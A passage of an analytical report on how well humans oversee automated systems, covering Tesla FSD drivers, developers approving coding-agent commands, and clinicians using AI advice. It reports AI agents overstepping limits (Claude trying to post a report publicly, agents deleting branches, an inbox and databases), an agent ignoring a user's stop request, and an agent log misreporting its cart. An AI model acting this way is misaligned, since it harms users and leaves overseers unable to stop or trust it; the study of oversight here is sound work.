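In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The answers should help to separate drivers who weren't watching from drivers who had no chance to intervene. NHTSA also asked for any studies of how drivers respond to such failures, but let Tesla deliver these late, along with some other answers.

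Counting the failures is laborious even for the manufacturer. By January 2026 Tesla had searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, but most of the results were irrelevant, and it still had 8,313 records to read by hand, according to an extension memo from NHTSA (2026).

The second investigation, EA26002, concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 with four crashes and moved it to a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, in March 2026. By then it included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA had six more possible cases to examine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a system that did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla had developed an update, but its own analysis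 suggested that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes that some may be missing from the count.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026, adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to act. This looks much like the expectation mismatch on the Volvo track, but the driver also can't see what the camera detects. A driver facing a low sun may still be able to make out the car ahead after the camera has stopped detecting it, and has little reason to take over if nothing on the screen changes.

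Both investigations still appear to be open in December 2026, with no published finding on whether drivers had enough time. Meanwhile, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two more fatal crashes, in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports another three. Tesla redacted the reasons for the two stops from its reports, so the public can't tell whether the drivers could have got the cars moving in time.

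### The evidence for Tesla's system

The strongest public case for FSD is Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence the company compiled to seek exemptions from European rules. Tesla compares miles driven with FSD in North America to miles driven manually, on the same class of road, in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The rate of major collisions with FSD was 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads (the streets that feed arterial roads) and 40% lower on local streets. Emergency braking activated 74 to 84% less often. FSD covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

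Tesla also tested the system in Europe with its own engineering fleet, which drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. But engineers are not typical customers, and the distance is too short to rule out a true rate of about one such collision every 265,000 miles.

Tesla counted warnings from its driver monitoring system to show that drivers stay attentive. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, 2.5% (about 13 million) came within seven seconds after a warning. The figure covers only inattention that the monitor can detect, so it would probably miss a driver who watches the road but expects the car to handle any problem. One exemption Tesla requested would let the car begin a manoeuvre while warning the driver to pay attention.

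The company acknowledges that its comparison did not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and it describes the results as associations, not estimates of FSD's effect. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and if they tend to do so in easy conditions, a larger share of the manual miles will be difficult ones.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent more than 18 months on its own assessment of Tesla's FSD Supervised before approving it for use in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics, and RDW checked how Tesla had collected them. It concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver.

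After approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", a term that RDW does not define. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The cars averaged only about 600 kilometres each, so many drivers were presumably still getting used to the system, and in the Volvo studies drivers often grew less careful with time. Fatal crashes are also rare enough that ordinary drivers would usually cover 24 million kilometres without one. RDW now requires reports from Tesla every month instead of every year, which should help it see what happens once drivers are used to the system.

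### What the critics dispute

Tesla's public claims have gone well beyond its European evidence. From July 2025, its executives said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for a Reuters examination of the claim, published in May 2026, and ten of them called the statistics misleading marketing.

The largest error was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Even that doesn't mean that FSD is three times safer, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every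 make have safety features that older ones lack. The original figure also included Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 but kept the airbag comparison, and now claims that FSD is seven times safer.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the European dashboard, because it compares Teslas with Teslas on similar roads. It also shows a much smaller difference. The reductions of 40 to 69% mean that cars using FSD went about 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions. The baseline is tougher than the national average, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but anyone deciding how far to trust the system would do better to start from the dashboard than from "ten times".

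There is also a dispute over which crashes to count. Tesla's public safety report includes a crash if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. Federal rules require manufacturers to report a crash if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that dangerous behaviour by the car can force a driver to take over moments before a collision. This matters for judging oversight because a takeover that comes too late is still a failure of oversight. However, most such crashes would probably happen within five seconds of the takeover, and the driver may well be to blame for a crash 25 seconds after it. Without the underlying data, it is hard to say how much the choice of cut-off changes the result.

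The letter, which Senator Blumenthal also signed, points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. It also criticises the federal data because NHTSA does not collect near-misses or require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven, so nobody can turn the reported crashes into rates. Electrek counts nearly 4,000 crash reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total, but believes that Tesla's cars have also driven more miles with driver assistance than any other company's. Reports can also be late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit after the agency received numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

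Reuters interviewed nine people who used to label video for Tesla, and seven of them said they would not trust FSD to drive them. They had reviewed footage of the system's behaviour, including its mistakes, but this work didn't show them how rare the mistakes were. Reuters did not view the videos, and Tesla did not respond to the news agency's detailed questions.

### Why a low crash rate does not show that drivers catch failures

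Suppose that all the disputes about method were over and everyone agreed on FSD's crash rate. It would still not reveal the drivers' catch rate, because the car and the driver produce it together:

*crashes per mile = failures per mile × (1 − catch rate) × chance that a miss ends in a crash + other crashes per mile*

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every missed failure ends in a crash and that there are no other crashes. Very different combinations of car and driver then have the same record:

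| Car fails dangerously once every | Drivers catch | Crash once every |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 99% | 5 million miles |
| 500,000 miles | 90% | 5 million miles |
| 2.5 million miles | 50% | 5 million miles |
| 5 million miles | 0% | 5 million miles |

In the first row, the drivers are an excellent safeguard, and the car would be dangerous without them. In the last, their supervision makes almost no difference. Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps drivers engaged. That is reasonable, but the dashboard's collision rates can't show how much of the safety comes from the driver and how much from the car.

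The table simplifies how drivers affect the crash rate. A driver who switches FSD off before a difficult junction lowers the crash rate by avoiding a failure rather than catching one. Drivers can also cause crashes. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports one case in which the driver had overridden the system. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so their crash rate comes much closer to measuring the machine alone.

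Tesla probably has much of the data it would need to better estimate how often drivers catch FSD's failures. Former employees told Reuters of clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and of screens in the Utah office that displayed miles between interventions. Counting interventions isn't enough, since drivers also take over because they are impatient or want a different lane, and many of those takeovers would count as false alarms. But engineers could replay a sample of takeovers in simulation to estimate how many prevented a crash. Dividing the number of prevented crashes by the total of prevented crashes and crashes that drivers failed to prevent would give a rough catch rate, at least for failures serious enough to end in a collision.

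A pedestrian is equally safe whether the driver or the software prevents a collision. If the dashboard's comparison held up with better controls, it would therefore be a good argument for allowing the product on the road, but a poor one for asking less of drivers, since drivers who were supposed to be watching helped produce the numbers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, came close to making the second argument in November 2025, when he told shareholders that the company would look closely at the safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let owners text while FSD drove. Six months later, Tesla had not done so.

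## What to expect from developers supervising coding agents

In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. How well this result applies to real use depends partly on what a permission prompt requires the reader to do.

### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. To run a command, the model sends the program the exact text, and the program checks it against a list of rules. In Claude Code, reading and searching files needs no permission, and users can write rules that allow or forbid other kinds of action. If no rule allows or forbids the command, the program stops and shows it to the user. The user can approve it once, approve it and turn off future prompts for it, or refuse.

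Users usually have little information when deciding whether to approve an agent's action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line. Some contain only a request to allow the action, with no context.

Even when users see the full command, they may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains, so the user would have to open the script to judge it. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports.

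### The study of 1,053 testers

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated. Each saw one clearly dangerous command, and 143 refused it. With so many testers, the margin of error from chance is only about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the commands to the automated classifier that replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its performance did not change with the length of the session. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

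| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that uses the classifier for most of the work would probably gain little by keeping the user as a backup. Testers caught only six, or 5%, of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers and classifier had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those commands. Both seem to have had trouble with some of the same ones. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the testers' catch rate on these commands was probably no higher than about 11%.

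The published results don't include a false-alarm rate for the testers. As a rough substitute, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. If testers refused harmless commands that often, their sensitivity, d′, was about 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the two developers in the earlier example. At a sensitivity of 0.8, catching 90% of dangerous commands would mean refusing about 69% of harmless ones. Users would therefore have to get better at telling the commands apart, which probably means reading them properly. Telling them to be more suspicious would not be enough. Late in a session, testers refused dangerous commands hardly more often than users refuse prompts of any kind.

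### Which way the result might be biased

Developers might do better in their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose and knew less about what was normal in the codebase. Someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable may knowingly approve a deletion. The testers were also being paid to take part in a coding study, and may have thought that refusing commands would delay it.

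Other features of the study probably made the failures easier to catch. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The command was also clearly dangerous, and it may have had little to do with the task because the experimenters had swapped it in. Real failures can look like sensible attempts to finish the job. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, but a busy user might have been glad that the agent had found another way. Real failures also happen much less often than once per session, and people are more likely to miss failures that are rare.

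It is hard to say which set of biases is larger, but developers at work would need more than six times the testers' catch rate to reach 90%.

Because each tester encountered only one dangerous command, the study can't show how much individuals differ in their ability to catch them. Perhaps one tester in seven catches nearly all dangerous commands, or every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven. Screening could work very well in the first case but would achieve nothing in the second.

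Fatigue may also be only part of the reason for the fall from 17% to 5% over a session. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so unless the experimenters randomized when each tester would see the dangerous command, some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Its announcement does not list the commands, and a careless or self-serving choice of them could have made the classifier look better than it is. That would less easily explain why 86% of testers approved something clearly dangerous, but an independent replication in developers' own projects would still be useful. The study also measured typical review rather than the best people can do, and Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes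 changes to production systems.

### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users see far fewer plans than permission prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in them, because rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for changes.

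Many users have reduced permission prompts or turned them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely. Allowing Python is almost as broad as allowing any command, because a Python script can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

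These settings lower the catch rate because users can't refuse a command they never see. If users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, and such commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, then with a quarter of sessions unchecked, users would catch about 10% of all dangerous commands at the prompt. The standing rules would lower that further. In the analysis of file damage, automatic approval had contributed to 80 of the 290 reports.

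Developers' own accounts are a little more reassuring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle approval prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Most said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One practitioner interviewed for the study said close review would defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys like this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

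Developers who review an agent's code carefully may be less careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of practices that worried them, approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But the result gives little support to the idea that users will supervise well once they have heard what can go wrong.

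### Tests in which failures were common

People have caught a larger share of failures in experiments where failures were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

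One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Many people would be happy for an assistant to make that call. Excluding it, participants blocked 68% of the overreach. They had several advantages over a developer responding to a coding agent's prompts. More than a third of the actions were failures, the whole session took about 11 minutes, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any money or personal data involved. Makers of coding agents could copy the plain descriptions, though the study can't show how much they helped.

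Yan also tested a design in which participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. These participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and they usually said yes when it did.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers caught faults in an agent's finished code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%.

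Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company might therefore gain more by selecting good programmers than by selecting the people who use agents most often.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a fault, they had gone beyond the required checks, but in only 40 had they looked at risks specific to the task. In one task, the agent's code calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the fault but did not recognise it.

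Participants also seldom realized they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a company can't rely on users to say when a task is beyond them. Seeing the agent fail openly seemed to help, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when correct work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

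Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm records of a web-browsing agent's work and asked whether its answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants scored 73% with the standard display and 77% with a redesigned one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With only 12 people, that difference could easily be due to chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

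An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how an agent's log can mislead its overseer. A participant using an agent to order food believed its log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

Supervisors can make up for some of this by stopping early. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they were supervising an agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Stopping early protects the user but causes false alarms, and some participants still missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

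### The case that experts supervise by other means

How often developers manually approve an agent's actions may be a poor measure of how well they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

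Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The news site The Decoder reported that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit a rise of four percentage points. The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions may well improve the work, but they don't show that users were catching dangerous actions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

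*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who did most of their supervising before and after the agent ran and rarely watched it work. Beforehand, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also worked out a plan with it and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Afterwards, they ran tests and reviewed the code. Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company.

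A developer who works this way could approve every prompt without reading it, score zero in a study like Anthropic's, and still catch most faulty code before it reached anyone. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project, also makes many coding mistakes easy to undo. For ordinary bugs, how often experts catch problems at the prompt is a poor measure of how well they supervise.

These methods have weaknesses. Some of the interviewed developers treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, but the hidden faults in the Python experiment passed all the automatic checks. Reviewers may also become less strict over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the software-sharing site GitHub. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while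 comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

The agents' code may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects had not risen over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer who approves 42% of the time also still approves far less often than a user who approves 97% of prompts.

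More seriously, reviewing code doesn't reveal everything an agent has done. The finished code may look perfect even if the agent ran a command that deleted a database or sent a password to a stranger. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit as an example of an irreversible error. Interrupting the agent is little help against a deletion that takes nine seconds. For failures like these, the useful expert practices are the ones carried out beforehand, such as restricting what the agent can reach and keeping backups it can't touch. One common restriction is a sandbox, an isolated area in which the agent can work without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* quotes Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

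Fewer prompts might also make the remaining ones worth reading. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 100 actions a day would see about one irreversible action a day and could reasonably spend a minute reviewing it. But this works only if the software reliably identifies irreversible actions, because the developer would depend on it to know when to look.

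### What users could still stop in two incidents

In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal log of agent failures, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the parallel versions of a project that developers use to keep separate pieces of work apart. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match certain names, and issued a command to delete the branches that matched. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

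A permission prompt would have given this user a chance to stop the deletion, but the problem would have been hard to spot. They had just asked the agent to delete branches, and the prompt would have shown a command that did so. They would have had to notice that the command applied to the remote server and work out which branches its pattern matched. After the command ran, recovery would have depended on whether someone still had a copy of the deleted branches.

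In the other incident, which Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. She noticed and told it to stop, but it carried on.

Unlike the first user, she had given a clear instruction, spotted the failure as it happened and tried to intervene. But her original instruction and her attempt to intervene were both messages to the agent, so they depended on the agent obeying them. A permission prompt is safer in this respect because the program around the model holds the command back until the user answers. An emergency stop needs the same kind of enforcement. A company that relies on users to interrupt its agent should therefore test whether the agent stops, as well as whether users notice problems in time.

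## What to expect from clinicians checking decision support

Clinicians are a strong test of whether selecting and training users makes them good overseers. They are the most heavily selected and trained of the three groups of users, and they may face a malpractice claim if they harm a patient. They also usually have minutes to consider a recommendation, while the drivers on the Volvo track had about a second and a half. If clinicians still often accept bad advice, a company should expect less from customers who have taken a short course, unless it can select them for something that medical training leaves out.

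### A trial of physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 experiment with 44 physicians. They were better prepared than most, because their 20-hour course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers offered 22 of them unaltered diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. The other 22 got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

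The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for citing evidence for and against each, for their single best diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the best diagnosis alone, they scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

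These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, since both groups had sound advice in the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the misled group's score for its best diagnosis was only about 62% when the advice was wrong. Even that figure overstates how well the physicians oversaw ChatGPT, because, according to NEJM Clinician, about 30% of them never consulted it and so avoided its mistakes without checking anything.

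The trial was small. It also had no group working without AI advice, so some of the gap may reflect help the misled group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. For a company relying on physicians as a safeguard, though, it matters more that many wrong answers got through.

### Experience, explanations and warnings

An earlier experiment on mammograms produced much lower catch rates. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

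| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the system's suggestions were right, so watching them work with a reliable system would not have shown which of them could manage without it. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct about twice as often as the others, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

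*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to supposed advice rather than a working product. The published summary of results also includes no unaided reading for comparison, and choosing the exact category on a graded scale is harder than deciding whether to call a patient back.

Experience has also helped in other specialties. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature by mistake, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 either way. With so few readers,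 the last result doesn't prove that experts are immune, but *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. Among programmers, too, skill at the underlying work had mattered more than experience with AI agents.

Clinicians don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happened when a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise, or readers may have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. But at the threshold the researchers chose, the AI also raised more false alarms, and readers didn't correct enough of its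 errors to make up for the extra ones. Final accuracy was therefore lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a colleague (85.0%).

One popular remedy, which US regulators have encouraged, is to have the software explain its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital clinicians, who judged the likely causes of patients' respiratory failure. Unlike the two experiments on physicians and radiologists above, this one measured participants' accuracy without advice, which was 73.0%. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 with one.

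The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations only reduced the loss to 9.1 points. The difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, though the interval allows for a benefit of up to 7.2 points.

The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray, showing which parts of the image had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmap for a biased model might highlight bone density, a sign of age, and leave the lungs blank. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To use the heatmap as a check, they had to understand what it represented and then realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant. A consistent bias is also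 hard to notice from a handful of patients, because pneumonia in an 82-year-old is plausible. The manufacturer is in a much better position than any one clinician to look for the pattern across many patients.

Users can't reliably tell whether the advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank their diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups felt more influenced by the chatbot than the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that they had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether they were right to. The 26 students became less accurate even though they had committed to an answer first, as the doctors in the sepsis study also did.

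A general warning might help a little. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about possible errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the rest. But people can notice that a system makes mistakes without knowing which recommendations are wrong. Participants who accepted biased advice more freely also tended to rate it as more helpful, so a company could draw the wrong conclusion from a satisfaction survey.

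### When clinicians reject sound advice

A clinician who ignored everything the software recommended would have a perfect catch rate, but would waste every sound recommendation.

Experts sometimes discount algorithmic advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that giving physicians access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About three quarters of studies have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

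That seems to conflict with the finding that radiologists followed wrong suggestions most of the time. Both findings may hold because clinicians who have already made up their minds tend to discount advice, while those who are unsure tend to adopt it, in both cases without checking whether it is right. The study of medical students is consistent with this explanation, since the chatbot helped the weakest students most.

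Overriding is most familiar from alerts, the warnings that clinical software displays about a clinician's own plan. A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without acting on it. If most alerts are trivial, clinicians get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a serious one out of habit. This is called alert fatigue. It closely resembles what happens to developers at permission prompts, except that developers get used to approving rather than refusing.

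Some of the best current figures come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model to review the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there are comments the clinician can choose to open. A red alert appears in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician doesn't have to change the plan.

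Penda put a lot of work into avoiding alert fatigue. An early version raised red alerts whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These alerts were reasonable, but clinics would have had to change their record-keeping drastically to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger a check on a section the clinician hadn't finished, which produced another red alert. Some clinicians had good reason to overrule the tool. One complained about getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

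Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. As a baseline, the software also generated alerts for clinicians without access to the tool but never displayed them. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference, partly because the software was slow and some alerts arrived too late to be useful. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their own figures compared with their peers'. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

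The improvement was uneven. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits unresolved to leaving none, while the clinician at the 90th percentile improved and then slipped back. Korom and colleagues suspect that clinicians around the 90th percentile had stopped engaging with the tool.

In a later randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. They judged 918 wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

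At least 150 of the clinicians' 232 outright rejections were of sound advice, even assuming they rejected every unsafe or neutral output. The clinicians were far from rejecting nearly everything, but when they rejected an alert, they were usually wrong. The experts judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts to be clinically justified.

### What better care at Penda says about oversight

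Despite the overriding, clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult than without it. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main part of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or one treatment error avoided for about every 14 visits.

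OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped to analyse it. The reviewing physicians also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. But they didn't know which group each case came from, and the reduction in treatment errors was three times as large in the main period as in the first month, when many clinicians weren't acting on the alerts. This is what one would expect if the advice caused the reduction.

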